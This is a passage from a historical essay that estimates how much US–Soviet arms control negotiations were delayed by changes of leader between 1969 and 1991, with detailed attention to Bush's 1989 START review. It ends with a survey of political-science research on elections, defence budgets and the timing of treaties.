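Shultz and Gromyko met in Geneva on 7 and 8 January 1985. Their communiqué said the negotiations would cover a "complex of questions concerning space and nuclear arms", to be considered and resolved together. The Los Angeles Times (1985) noted that Gromyko had used a very similar phrase on his arrival. The Americans wanted to fix an opening date at once, but the Soviets preferred to settle it later.

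The new talks had three parts: strategic weapons, intermediate-range weapons, and defence and space. Both sides had changed position. The Soviets returned while the American missiles were still in Europe, and the Americans agreed to put space on the agenda, which they had been unwilling to do on Soviet terms in July. A Soviet spokesman denied that his government had reversed itself, a claim that was easier to defend because these were new negotiations with a new subject than it would have been if the old ones had simply resumed.

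| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 1983 – 9 February 1984 | 78 | American missiles arriving; Andropov dying |
| 9 February – 6 November 1984 | 271 | Chernenko takes over; Vienna offer fails; US election campaign |
| 6 November 1984 – 8 January 1985 | 63 | Exchange of letters; Shultz–Gromyko meeting |
| 8 January – 12 March 1985 | 63 | Preparations; Chernenko dies two days before the opening |

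Chernenko's death did not change the opening date of the Geneva talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Geneva Arms Talks to Open as Planned Today Despite Death* gave a likely explanation, that the Soviet negotiators were working from instructions approved days or weeks earlier. The Soviet leaders also settled the succession quickly. Gorbachev told The Moscow Times (1995) that he called a Politburo meeting for ten o'clock on the night Chernenko died, and the party elected him the next day.

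### Gorbachev and the INF Treaty

The INF talks had run for almost 24 months under Brezhnev and Andropov without an agreement. Gorbachev became leader on 11 March 1985, and the two countries signed the INF Treaty 33 months later, on 8 December 1987. In the treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to give up its SS-20s, which the three previous leaders had refused to do. Gorbachev's succession almost certainly led to an earlier agreement, so the delay attributable to it is negative.

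Few people could have known this in advance. On the day of Gorbachev's election, Reagan told Shultz and other advisers that it would be unforgivable to miss the opportunities the new situation offered, though he thought the outcome was hard to predict. Time magazine wrote that there was no reason to expect Gorbachev to yield more than Chernenko had, and that his energy would make him a more formidable opponent. In his first speech as leader, Gorbachev opposed new weapons "in space or on earth", which was already Soviet policy.

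Some of what followed might have happened under another leader, because the Soviet economy was under strain and any successor would have had to deal with it. In June 1984 Gorbachev told Soviet officials that national income had to grow by at least 4 per cent a year to improve living standards and strengthen defence. According to official figures, it grew by an average of 3.6 per cent in 1981–1982 and by 3.9 per cent in 1983.

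But Andropov had asked for the economic study that produced this target, and he still refused to give up the missiles. The other candidates Burt had listed in 1983 included Grigory Romanov, whose experience was in managing military industry, and Viktor Grishin, the 69-year-old party chief in Moscow. Economic pressure made a change of policy more attractive but did not guarantee that a new leader would choose one.

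We cannot know how many months Gorbachev saved, because we don't know when, if ever, an older leader would have accepted a treaty. Removing the obstacle in the Soviet leadership did not produce a quick agreement, as the INF Treaty was signed 33 months after he took office. Gorbachev inherited the January communiqué, in which Gromyko had just secured a link between intermediate-range missiles, strategic weapons and space. Moscow had to abandon that link before the two governments could sign the INF Treaty by itself, more than three years before START I.

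## From Reagan to Bush: the 1989 review of START

After signing the INF Treaty, Reagan hoped to complete START before leaving office, but he ran out of time. When the delegations left Geneva in November 1988, they had a joint draft treaty of about 400 pages, with brackets around the passages still in dispute. They had agreed that each side could keep 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Ballistic missiles could carry no more than 4,900 of those warheads. The Soviets would halve their heavy missiles to 154 and cut their total throw weight by about half.

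Reagan's government suggested resuming the START talks on 15 February 1989. Moscow accepted, but Bush postponed them to allow time for a review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Veteran Kissinger Team Takes the Wary Route to Arms Control*. They resumed on 19 June, 150 days after his inauguration. No session was due in the first 26 of those days, so the change of president accounts for 124 days of delay.

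This is the firmest such estimate for any change of leader between 1968 and 1991 because no invasion or walkout intervened, although the February date was tentative. On 26 December, Politburo member Alexander Yakovlev told Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, that Gorbachev wanted progress "without long pauses". Blanton reports in *U.S. Policy and the Revolutions of 1989* that Matlock could only reply that Bush would not be ready by 15 February.

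The 124 days do not include any time lost to the election before the inauguration, which cannot be counted in days. Blanton, who directs the National Security Archive, calls 1988 a lost year for arms control, mainly because Bush, as a candidate, wanted no agreement that might expose him to attack from the right. Matlock thought a START treaty had been possible that year, and blamed the failure to reach one on the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, and the loss of aides who shared Reagan's aims. An American paper attached to Scowcroft's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1989) suggests that the Soviets had put off serious discussion of missile defence partly in the hope that the next president would scale back SDI.

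### The review

At their meeting in New York in December 1988, Bush told Gorbachev that he would need a little time but had no intention of stalling. He repeated the point in a letter that Kissinger delivered in January, writing that his advisers had to think through the whole range of issues, especially arms control, and that he did not mean to slow or reverse the progress of the past two years. The letter appears in the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *President-Elect Bush Informs Mikhail Gorbachev of His Need for Time*.

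The review began in February, when Bush ordered a general study of relations with the Soviet Union. Officials who had stayed on from Reagan's government wrote it. Brent Scowcroft, once again national security adviser, found it too vague and asked his own staff to draft a directive instead. The National Security Council discussed the Soviet study on 5 April, according to its list of *NSC Meetings*. Bush signed the directive only in September, as the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media notes. The START talks had been running for three months by then, so his government evidently did not need a finished Soviet policy to negotiate.

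Bush delayed the start of a separate review of defence strategy until early March because the Senate would not confirm his first choice for secretary of defence, John Tower. Dick Cheney eventually took the post.

The study needed for START came last. Bush ordered it in National Security Review 14 (*Review of United States Arms Control Policies*, 1989), which gave officials until 1 May to make recommendations on START and the parallel talks on defence and space. The file copy is dated 3 April, although the Office of the Historian places the order in March. If April is right, the government had spent ten weeks on other things, and Bush commissioned the study 47 days after the talks should have opened. Linton Brooks of the National Security Council staff, who submitted the draft order, thought its deadlines for these two subjects "exceptionally ambitious" (Brooks, in *Memorandum From Linton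 Brooks of the National Security Council Staff*).

Time reported that Secretary of State James Baker went to Moscow in May to propose a date for the talks, probably in June. If his meeting with Gorbachev on 11 May counts as Washington declaring itself ready, the review took 111 days.

| Period, 1989 | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January – 15 February | 26 | No session due |
| 15 February – 3 April | 47 | General reviews of Soviet policy and defence |
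| 3 April – 11 May | 38 | NSR-14 under way; Baker prepares to visit Moscow |
| 11 May – 19 June | 39 | National Security Council meetings; instructions for the delegation |

Baker offered the date for resuming the talks before Bush had decided what his negotiators would say. The National Security Council discussed the basic aims of the talks on 25 May, took up missile defence and the size of the cuts on 8 June, and met again on 14 and 15 June. The last meeting took about an hour on a Thursday afternoon, and the talks were to resume on Monday. Robert Gates, Scowcroft's deputy, sent Bush a dense 17-page analysis of the issues and told him he did not need to read it beforehand. Bush marked it as weekend reading. According to the records, he made his decisions on 19 or 20 June, when the delegations were already back in Geneva.

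### The choices before Bush

NSR-14 had examined individual negotiating positions but not whether the thinking behind them was right. Scowcroft therefore raised larger questions in his briefing for the 15 June meeting.

One question in the review was whether START should aim mainly at deep cuts or at making war less likely. Reagan had promised to halve strategic weapons, but under his counting rules a bomber carrying 16 bombs counted as one warhead, so the United States would probably keep more than 9,000 weapons and cut its force by only 25 to 30 per cent. The briefing also argued that cuts alone do not make either side safer. Hiding 500 weapons would gain a cheater very little if each country had 10,000, but could be decisive if each had 1,000.

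Bush also had to decide how much cheating the United States must be able to detect. The existing approach aimed to catch almost any violation by the Soviet missile force, which required expensive intelligence systems and allowing Soviet inspectors into sensitive American sites. The alternative was to catch only militarily significant violations, in time to respond. This was more practical, but someone had to decide how much cheating was tolerable. The Joint Chiefs were best placed to do so but had struggled with such judgements before. The Senate might also reject a treaty that seemed to excuse cheating.

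Mobile missiles were the most awkward subject. A missile on a truck or train is hard to locate, which makes it hard to destroy in a surprise attack and hard to count. Reagan's negotiators had proposed banning them, but in April Bush decided to build two, the M-X on trains and a smaller one called Midgetman that would travel by road. The Soviets were already deploying two of their own.

Reagan had left the missile programmes unsettled, and by law Bush had to send Congress a spending plan by 15 February, the day the talks were due to resume (Office of the Historian). Bush had a good reason to want some time, since it is difficult to negotiate limits on a weapon without knowing whether one's own country will build it. He chose to build the missiles but kept the proposal to ban them, at least until the two sides could agree on how to verify a limit, so his decision did not change the opening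 American position.

Scowcroft's *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, with its attached papers, records six main decisions by Bush.

| Subject | Reagan's position | Bush's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Total missiles and bombers | 1,600 | Kept |
| Spare missiles outside launchers | Limits on mobile, heavy and most newer land-based types | Limits extended to two more Soviet missiles and all future types |
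| Cruise missiles on bombers | Count ten for each bomber equipped to carry them | Kept |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban | Kept, pending verification |
| Testing missile defences in space | Permitted under a broad reading of the 1972 ABM treaty | Kept |
| Deploying missile defences | Permitted after an agreed period, on six months' notice | Kept |

Bush changed one position out of six, and he made that one tougher. Scowcroft settled 14 smaller questions himself. He mostly kept Reagan's positions or asked for more study, but he dropped the demand for "movable" missiles, which crews would rotate among many shelters. The Pentagon had no programme to build these missiles. He also withdrew a reserve position that would have let both countries test and modernise heavy missiles. He kept the American proposals for two forms of factory inspection but told the negotiators not to press them while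 Washington reconsidered. The papers also made clear that the United States would not reopen anything the two sides had already agreed.

Cheney told Bush that the fundamentals were sound, and a review that confirms the old policy can still be worthwhile, but this one put off too many decisions. Scowcroft's staff found that the study supported none of the options for the rules on moving and monitoring mobile missiles. The Soviets had repeatedly said there could be no treaty without limits on sea-launched cruise missiles, but the government still had to do its preparatory work on them, according to Scowcroft's briefing.

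The same happened to the ideas that might have made the treaty more Bush's own. In early June, *Memorandum From Richard Davis of the National Security Council Staff* (Davis 1989) mentioned looking for chances to put a "Bush imprint on START". Most of the new ideas involved limiting missiles with MIRVs. According to Scowcroft's briefing, the first round of talks was the best time to offer one, but nobody had thoroughly analysed the consequences. Bush sent the delegation back without such a proposal and made one nine months later.

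### Why a Republican vice president stopped Republican talks

Bush brought in his own people, whereas Ford, who had also been vice president to a Republican, had kept most of Nixon's SALT team. Matlock, one of the few who stayed under Bush, compared the change to a "hostile takeover". Baker was new to arms control. On 2 February, 13 days before the talks were due, Bush nominated Richard Burt, formerly the State Department's senior official for Europe, as START negotiator. Robert Blackwill, who handled Soviet affairs on the National Security Council staff, started on 13 March (Office of the Historian).

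A team like this could hardly have agreed on its own position by mid-February, but it could have reopened the talks then with Reagan's position, as it more or less did in June.

Some of the newcomers disliked Reagan's aims. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986 he had been willing to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and a senior official told Time that this "scared the hell out of Bush". Bush and his advisers regarded the weapons as an indispensable deterrent, according to The National Interest's *George Bush and the Spring of 1989*. He did not oppose cuts, but he wanted to proceed carefully and had to consider the Navy's objections to submarine inspections. Scowcroft had opposed the INF Treaty. Some of Kissinger's former associates on the new team thought the limit of 1,600 missiles and bombers was too low and would have preferred 2,000. One of Bush's nominees correctly predicted in January that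 they would set aside their doubts and move on. Distrust of Reagan's aims helps explain why Bush wanted a review, but it had little effect on the result.

Bush's advisers also doubted Gorbachev. Scowcroft wrote in his memoirs that Gorbachev had seemed potentially more dangerous than earlier Soviet leaders, whose aggression had kept the West alert. Cheney guessed on television that Gorbachev's reforms would fail and that someone more hostile would replace him. In April the CIA reported that its analysts disagreed about whether the changes in Soviet policy would last.

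The possibility that Gorbachev might soon fall was a poor reason to delay START in particular, because it made sense to get his signature on cuts and inspections while he was willing to give it. One of Bush's aides partly answered this point, telling the Los Angeles Times that the United States should be able to recover "without great agony" if relations soured. That was a reason to be careful about what to sign, but the delegation could have been careful while negotiating in Geneva.

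Politics also contributed to the pause. Richard Herrmann, who was at the State Department at the time, recalled that Bush wanted to get out of Reagan's shadow and be known for his own decisions. Paul Nitze, who had just retired as Reagan's arms control adviser, said much the same in public. Bush was also more vulnerable to criticism from the right than Reagan had been. Nine days before the inauguration, the Heritage Foundation published Holmes's *In Nuclear Arms Talks, Go Slow on START* (1989), and Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA analyst, remembered the new team as always worried about Republican hardliners.

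The best explanation for the pause is that Bush had a new staff and wanted an identity separate from Reagan's. He had to show that his policy was more than an extension of the last one, while a president from the other party would have been distinct from Reagan from the first day. The June decisions suggest that Bush had no serious objections to the treaty.

### A missed opportunity or a mistake avoided

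During the spring Gorbachev complained that the negotiations were losing momentum. In April he told Margaret Thatcher that some people in the White House had begun to think the success of his reforms would be bad for the West. In June he told Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, that the National Security Council had a special group to discredit him. There was a group, led by the Soviet specialist Condoleezza Rice, but Blanton finds that its purpose was to watch for his possible fall or replacement.

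Bush clearly lost some trust in Moscow because of the pause, but Gorbachev was no less willing to negotiate, since he accepted the June date and soon began making concessions. The Soviet leaders of 1969, by contrast, took four months to answer once Nixon was finally ready.

Historians disagree about whether the pause did lasting harm. Blanton argues that it did, because Gorbachev's power to deliver arms cuts was shrinking throughout 1989 and the opportunity Bush passed up never returned. Matlock took a similar view in his memoir, as did Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, who called his chapter on the period "The Lost Year".

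Blanton's best examples come from outside START. In May 1989 Gorbachev offered Baker the withdrawal of all Soviet short-range nuclear missiles from Eastern Europe by 1991. Baker thought the offer one-sided because the Soviets had many more such weapons. Bush withdrew America's own forward-based tactical weapons in the autumn of 1991, when Gorbachev was too weak for a longer series of matching cuts. If that was a lost opportunity, the delay lasted more than two years, and resuming START in February 1989 would not have prevented it.

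Kramer, in *Reagan, Bush, and Gorbachev*, defends Bush's caution during the upheavals in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, where a rash move might have provoked a crackdown. He thinks that policymakers deserve credit for doing nothing when the main alternative is to do something stupid, and that time helped both governments adjust to each other. Blanton partly agrees, since he believes American passivity left room for the East Europeans to make their own revolutions.

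Kramer's defence is much weaker for START. He concedes that the review took far too long and ended by reaffirming the existing position. Sending the delegation back in February with almost the same instructions would have been a reasonable, cautious choice.

Officials also argued in 1989 that if the United States waited, Gorbachev would keep making concessions. In September the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, visited Baker in Wyoming and dropped the demand that a START treaty depend on an American promise to stay in the 1972 ABM treaty. Those who favoured waiting could claim this major concession as a success, but Shevardnadze made it three months after the talks had resumed, and nothing suggests that an earlier start would have prevented it. *Negotiating Primacy* traces the American success in START to an approach that Bush carried on from Reagan, so the favourable terms probably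 owed little to the pause.

### Four months and the treaty of 1991

Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991, 772 days after the talks resumed. If the talks had resumed in February 1989 and taken just as long, the two sides would have had a treaty by 29 March 1991.

Four more months of talks in Geneva probably would not have settled the main disagreements, because the negotiators needed decisions from their governments. In June 1989 the two sides still disagreed about mobile missiles, cruise missiles on ships and bombers, a separate limit on warheads for land-based missiles, and the link to missile defence. The extra time would have helped with drafting, but the Americans still would not have known how to verify a limit on sea-launched cruise missiles or whether Congress would pay for the M-X trains.

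Later events had more influence on the timetable. In February 1990 two leading senators, John Warner and Sam Nunn, warned Bush that Congress would stop funding his new strategic weapons unless there was a breakthrough in arms control. A month later Bush proposed to Gorbachev that START eliminate mobile missiles with MIRVs and that a second treaty eliminate MIRVs on all land-based missiles. After the Gulf War of early 1991, with the Soviet economy in steep decline, he told his officials to hurry to complete a treaty in time for a summer summit in Moscow. START was still on the National Security Council's agenda on 6 June, according to Scowcroft (1991), and the negotiators finished on 29 July, two days before the signing ceremony. The last weeks of START support what an American official had told the Los Angeles Times at the start of the pause, that governments make hard decisions of this kind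 only when they face a deadline.

The pause therefore delayed the treaty by zero to four months, and probably by less than two. A much larger effect is conceivable but unlikely. With an earlier start, the two leaders might have aimed to sign at their 1990 Washington summit, before the Gulf War and the worst of the Soviet decline. But they would have had to settle everything more than a year sooner than they did, and four extra months probably wouldn't have been enough.

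Even a short delay could have mattered, because the Soviet Union ceased to exist five months after the signing, before the Senate had approved the treaty. Bush's government then had to bring Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan into it through a protocol signed in May 1992, and START I did not enter into force until 5 December 1994. If the treaty had been signed in March 1991, the Senate would have had nine months to approve it before the collapse, and it had approved the INF Treaty in less than six. But the Soviet legislature would also have had to approve START, in a year that included an attempted coup. Even with the treaty in force, the United States would still have needed new agreements with the three republics, which had Soviet strategic missiles on their territory.

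## How many years were lost in total

The table compares the five cases, with all figures in days. The 1983–1985 gap starts on 8 December 1983, when the last START round ended, and each of the other gaps starts at the new president's inauguration.

| Case | Talks gap | Review time | Attributable delay, low | Attributable delay, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon, 1969 | 301 | 142 | 192 | 301 |
| Reagan, 1981–82 | 525 | 474 | 183 | 525 |
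| Soviet successions and US election, 1983–85 | 460 | None | 0 | 271 |
| Bush, 1989 | 150 | 111 | 124 | 124 |
| **Total** | **1,436** | **727** | **499** | **1,221** |
| Ford and Carter, 1976–77 (outside the total) | No long break | 67 | 120 | About 550 |

### The high total

The four talks gaps add up as follows:

301 + 525 + 460 + 150 = 1,436 days, or about 3.9 years.

The gaps took up about 17 per cent of the 8,227 days from Nixon's inauguration to the signing of START I. The dates used to calculate the gaps are fairly certain. One volume from the Office of the Historian gives 21 June instead of 19 June as the date the 1989 talks resumed, which would add only two days.

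Attributing all 1,436 days to leadership changes assumes that the old leaders would have been negotiating throughout. That is plausible for 1969. According to Russian Life (2007), the Soviet Foreign Ministry said it was willing to discuss strategic arms on the day Nixon took office. The assumption is plainly wrong for the first 26 days of Bush's presidency, when no session was due. It is also hard to defend for 189 days of the 1983–1985 gap, which fell either before Andropov died or after Reagan had won re-election. Without those two periods, the total is 1,221 days, or 3.3 years, which is the most the evidence supports.

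### The low total

A sceptic can bring the figure down much further. Each line of the next table makes one judgement in the sceptic's favour.

| Judgement | Days removed | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: all four gaps | – | 1,436 |
| The American missiles in Europe caused the whole gap of 1983–85 | 460 | 976 |
| The opening of the INF talks, seven months before START, ended Reagan's gap | 211 | 765 |
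| A re-elected Carter would have resumed the INF talks only at the end of May 1981 | 131 | 634 |
| Moscow caused the delay after 31 July 1969 | 109 | 525 |
| No session was due before 15 February 1989 | 26 | 499 |

The result is about 1.4 years, or 6 per cent of the period.

The 1969 line depends on what Washington offered that June. The Office of the Historian reproduces Rogers's report that he told Dobrynin the United States would be ready to begin talks on 30 or 31 July. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Dobrynin handed Nixon a draft announcement in October naming 17 November as the opening date. Moscow took 131 days to reply, but even an immediate yes would not have opened the talks before the end of July, so the slow reply delayed them by at most 109 days. Counting lost time up to the end of July, rather than only up to the June offer, raises the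 low estimate for Nixon from about five months to a little over six.

Whether the INF talks should count as the end of Reagan's gap is partly a matter of definition. A good argument for counting them is that Reagan inherited them, whereas START was a new negotiation. ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), from an association that collects diplomats' recollections, says that the new administration decided to continue the INF talks and that the open question was the forum. Someone who cares only about strategic weapons could set Reagan's delay at zero, the low estimate for START, which would make the low total 316 days but leave out an interruption that did occur.

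### The judgement that matters most

The total depends most on the judgement about what caused the 1983–1985 gap. That judgement accounts for 460 of the 937 days between the highest and lowest totals.

There is a strong case that NATO's missile deployment stopped the START talks. According to FAS's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) Chronology*, Moscow refused to set a date for more talks because, it said, the deployment had changed "the strategic situation". In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny recalled his Soviet counterpart, Karpov, telling him that the Soviets would not return to START until the INF problem was resolved. This agrees with the report McFarlane passed to Reagan in December 1983, in which Rowny wrote that the Soviets had "marked time" throughout the last round, probably because they were waiting to see what happened with INF. Chernenko, in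 a Pravda interview quoted in Time's *Surprise*, also made talks conditional on a return to the situation before the deployment.

But the missiles were still there when the Soviets returned. The United States had 102 operational at the end of 1984 and 118 by the end of March 1985, according to *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (Staples, 1988), a paper by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The deployment explains why the Soviets left but not why they returned when they did. The American election is the obvious candidate for explaining the timing. The agency credited allied firmness, which may also be right, although it had an interest in saying so.

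Zero is therefore probably too low for 1984, and a few months is more likely. With three months for 1984 and the midpoints of the ranges for Nixon and Reagan, the four cases total roughly 800 days, a little over two years. The midpoints are only a convenience, and the true figure for Reagan could be almost anywhere in the range.

The 1976–1977 disruption should be counted separately because the delegations kept meeting for most of it. Carter's new proposal set the talks back by 120 to 246 days, depending on whether the recovery ended in May or September 1977. The low figure is consistent with Time's *As anxious Europe watches, the U.S. and U.S.S.R. begin serious arms talks*, which reports that Carter backed away from his proposal seven weeks after the Soviets rejected it. Ford's election year may have delayed them by anything from zero to ten months. The combined delay is four to eighteen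 months. Adding this to the attributable delays in the other four cases would widen their range to between 1.7 and 4.8 years.

### Errors in the counting

It is easy to count the delay in 1984 twice, because the Soviet succession and the American election overlapped. The Soviet Union had a gravely ill leader for 458 of the 460 days of the START gap, and 334 of those days fell before the American election. Adding the two periods together could therefore give 792 days of delay in a gap of 460. The narrower estimates overlap as well. The succession may explain up to 141 days after Andropov's death, and the election up to 271, but both counts start on the same day in February 1984, so together they cover at most 271 days, not 412.

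The motives overlapped too. CIA analysts thought Soviet policy reflected both a wish to limit the political damage in Europe from the deadlock over missiles and calculations about the American campaign. A government with several reasons to wait may keep waiting after one of them is removed. Counting only changes of leader would exclude the election, because Reagan won it, and allow only the 141 days, which would reduce the high total to 1,091.

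A day without a session is also not necessarily a day without progress. The dates of the negotiating rounds in the agency's INF paper show that delegations spent much of their time at home even when the talks were going well. Full rounds took up 582 of the 999 days from the opening on 12 March 1985 to the end of the last round on 6 December 1987, and the breaks between rounds lasted four to twelve weeks. At that rate, if talks had continued through the four gaps, the delegations would have been in session for only about 840 of those 1,436 days.

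The two governments did some of their most useful work in those breaks. At Geneva in November 1985, two weeks after the third round had ended, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the principle of halving their nuclear arms. SALT I had also advanced outside the formal talks. Kissinger writes in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that his private exchanges with Dobrynin became the main venue for relations between the two governments from 1971 and produced the agreed approach to SALT that May. He is not a neutral judge of his own channel, but the formal talks had been stuck.

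Time can also be lost while talks are in session. Rowny's last round of 1983 produced nothing new except a Soviet agreement to form a working group on confidence-building measures, such as notifying each other of military activities. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) calls the INF talks of 1981–1983 "ritualized time-fillers", conducted while both governments waited to see whether NATO would stay united on the missiles. The low total ends Reagan's gap on the day those talks opened, so it may be too low if they were mostly for show and did not make a treaty more likely.

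Finally, a late start can delay a signature by less than the time lost. The 124 days lost in 1989 probably delayed the signature of the START treaty by less than two months, because progress on the hard issues that remained came when ministers and presidents met. The treaty was about 90 per cent complete in November 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times, but Bush and Gorbachev did not sign it until 32 months later. When Baker met Shevardnadze in Wyoming in September 1989, he withdrew the proposal to ban mobile missiles, provided Congress paid for the American ones. In May 1990 they settled how to count cruise missiles on bombers. The first 150 American bombers could carry up to 20 each but would count as carrying 10, while the first 210 Soviet bombers could carry 12 and would count as carrying 8. At the Washington summit a few weeks later, the two sides agreed to a limit of 1,100 warheads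 on mobile missiles.

Opening the INF talks in early 1981 would almost certainly not have produced the treaty any sooner, because it could not be agreed until Gorbachev took power.

SALT I is harder to judge. The Office of the Historian's *SALT I, 1969–1972* uses the title "From Stalemate to Breakthrough" for the 269 days from 24 August 1970 to 20 May 1971, a period nearly as long as the whole gap of 1969. Nixon and Brezhnev were in power throughout. If the talks had started earlier, the stalemate and the agreement might both have come sooner, or Nixon might still have waited for a summit in the spring of an election year.

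The treaties as a group were therefore probably delayed much less than the talks. But a delay in talks can also set a treaty back by longer than the delay itself, as happened with SALT II, because new weapons gave the negotiators more to settle.

### A year per transition?

Between 1969 and 1989 the presidency changed hands five times. At Miller's rate of roughly a year per change, the talks would have lost about five years. If Ford's succession is counted as zero days lost, the estimates for the five changes add up to between 619 and 1,196 days (1.7 to 3.3 years), an average of four to eight months per change.

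| New president | Attributable delay | Close to a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon, 1969 | 6 to 10 months | Yes, at the high end |
| Ford, 1974 | None, and perhaps a saving | No |
| Carter, 1977 | 4 to 8 months | No |
| Reagan, 1981 | 6 to 10 months for INF; 0 to 17 for START | Yes, for INF at the high end; START uncertain |
| Bush, 1989 | 4 months | No |

The rule holds best for Nixon and Reagan, who both took over from the other party and were in no hurry to negotiate. Carter also took over from the other party but wanted a treaty quickly, and he lost most of his time repairing the damage from his first offer. Bush and Ford each succeeded a president of their own party. Five cases are too few to say which of these differences mattered, but a change of party alone was evidently not enough to cause a year's delay.

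Miller was more accurate about the timing of talks. He wrote that Reagan held arms control "in abeyance for nearly a year" before opening the INF talks, and the gap was 314 days. His rule fails when people treat a gap in talks as delay caused by the change in leadership.

His warning that two years in every four may be bad ones for arms control looks too pessimistic as a measure of lost time. Even if every gap is counted in full and the highest figure for 1976–1977 is added, the total is about 24 per cent of the period, about half his figure. But he was also counting years in which the talks suffered without stopping.

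The rule does not apply to Soviet successions either. The change from Brezhnev to Andropov interrupted no talks, Chernenko's succession delayed them by zero to five months, and Gorbachev's saved time. The totals above do not subtract that time, or whatever time Ford saved at Vladivostok. A net figure for all eight changes of leader would be lower than the gross one, possibly much lower, but nobody can calculate it.

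## What studies of elections and arms agreements find

Political scientists have studied more treaties, the defence budget, votes in Congress and changes of leader in other countries to get more evidence than five changes of president can provide. Most of this work measures agreements or spending, and very little measures delay.

### Treaties and the electoral calendar

If elections determine when arms control treaties are signed, the treaties should cluster in particular years of the four-year presidential term. Albers and Albers (1986), in *Defense Outlays and Arms Control in the Election Cycle*, proposed three rules for when the United States could sign agreements. Under these rules, most agreements would come in the last two years of a term.

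*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists 15 major arms control treaties since 1945, which can be used to check this. Its table dates New START, the US–Russian strategic arms treaty, to 2009, but Barack Obama signed it in April 2010. George H. W. Bush signed START II, the follow-up to START I, in January 1993, 17 days before he left office, so it counts as a fourth-year treaty.

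| Year of term | Treaties signed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 0 |
| Second | Threshold Test Ban (1974), Conventional Forces in Europe (1990), SORT (2002), New START (2010) | 4 |
| Third | Limited Test Ban (1963), Outer Space (1967), SALT II (1979), INF (1987), START I (1991) | 5 |
| Fourth | Non-Proliferation (1968), two SALT I agreements (1972), Peaceful Nuclear Explosions (1976), START II (1993), Comprehensive Test Ban (1996) | 6 |

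Eleven of the 15 treaties fall in the last two years, as the rules predict, but most of that support comes from treaties that already existed when Albers and Albers published in 1986. Seven of those eight earlier treaties fit the rules, compared with only four of the seven that came later, which is about what chance would give.

The finding that no agreements were signed in the first year of a presidential term has held up better. If signings fell at random across the term, and the two agreements of May 1972 count as one event, the chance that none of the 14 would fall in a first year is about 2 per cent. For the seven later treaties alone, the chance is 13 per cent, which is weak evidence of a pattern.

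Between 1961 and New START, no treaty on the list was signed in the first year of a presidential term. A change of president can't be the whole reason, because five of those 13 first years belonged to presidents who were already in office. The finding also depends on leaving the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War off the list. According to the Nixon Foundation, Nixon and Brezhnev signed it on 22 June 1973, five months into Nixon's second term. It obliged the two countries to consult if either faced a nuclear conflict.

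Signing dates are a poor guide to when talks start. The SALT talks, the formal INF talks, the Geneva talks of 1985 and the resumed START talks of 1989 all opened in the first year of a presidential term. Treaties take time to negotiate, so a new president would rarely sign one in his first year even if he sent the delegation back to the talks on his first day.

Counting summits instead has its own problems. *Summit Meetings* (2021), a study of meetings between the two powers since 1943, points out that wars in which they or their allies take opposite sides are likely to make meetings rarer, and that people expect little from routine summits. A count of summits may therefore reflect wars, and may include meetings that achieved very little.

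### Budgets and votes in Congress

Zuk and Woodbury (1986), in *U.S. Defense Spending, Electoral Cycles, and Soviet-American Relations*, found essentially no two-year or four-year cycle in five major kinds of defence spending. Such a cycle could appear if presidents spent more before elections to look tough. War and relations with Moscow largely explained the irregular pattern of spending after 1945.

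Albers and Albers did find a political pattern in defence spending. They describe spending as a series of nearly straight lines whose slope changed when a new president took office, a war started or a postwar drawdown ended. The two results are compatible, because a new president can put spending on a new course without raising it before the next election. Neither result is much evidence about negotiations, since Ford could put SALT II aside in 1976 without changing the budget.

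Morrow (1991), in *Electoral and Congressional Incentives and Arms Control*, studied the bargaining itself. He assumed that voters judge a government on its record, so a president with a bad economy has a greater need for success abroad and will offer Moscow more to get it. In data from the 1970s, American concessions did increase as inflation rose. But the data cover only one decade, and inflation was high in both 1974, when the outline of SALT II was agreed, and 1979, when the treaty was signed. Negotiators may have conceded more in those years because they were close to a deal, rather than because of inflation.

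His findings on the Soviet side are more useful for explaining delay. Moscow conceded less when a critical defence vote was approaching in Congress, because it had no reason to make concessions to stop weapons that Congress might refuse to fund anyway. After the vote, it offered more if Congress had backed the weapons and less if Congress had refused.

This gives some support to the idea that Moscow was slow to accept talks in 1969 because it was waiting for Congress to vote on Safeguard. But Morrow's data don't cover 1969, and agreeing to a date for opening talks is a much smaller step than making a concession on a weapon.

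*International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) presents a formal model in which a foreign government's proposal before an election can also help or hurt the incumbent. Leaders consider who will control policy after the vote when they bargain, and the election influences which deals they will accept. American officials suspected the Soviets of waiting for this sort of reason in 1984, when a success in the talks would have helped Reagan. The model offers an explanation for such waiting, but it doesn't measure how much of the 1984 gap came from it.

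### The price of ratification

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz partly disagree with the American saying that it took a Nixon to go to China, which means that only a president with a record of hostility to Communism could safely befriend a Communist government. They think a more dovish president could have gone too, but that "his ticket would have been more expensive". They developed the argument for arms control treaties.

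In Kreps and colleagues' model, every politician weighs military effort against the other uses of a country's resources. If the country devotes a share *m* of its resources to the military and its rival devotes a share *f*, the politician's satisfaction is:

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

The first part is what remains for other purposes. The fraction *m* / (*m* + *f*) is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing for, and *g* is how much the politician cares about winning it. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves.

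Suppose that the United States devotes 15 per cent of its resources to the military and its rival 10 per cent, and that a treaty would cut both by a third. With invented values of 0.9 for a hawk and 0.4 for a dove, the formula gives these results:

| President | No treaty | Both sides cut | Rival cheats and does not cut |
|---|---|---|---|
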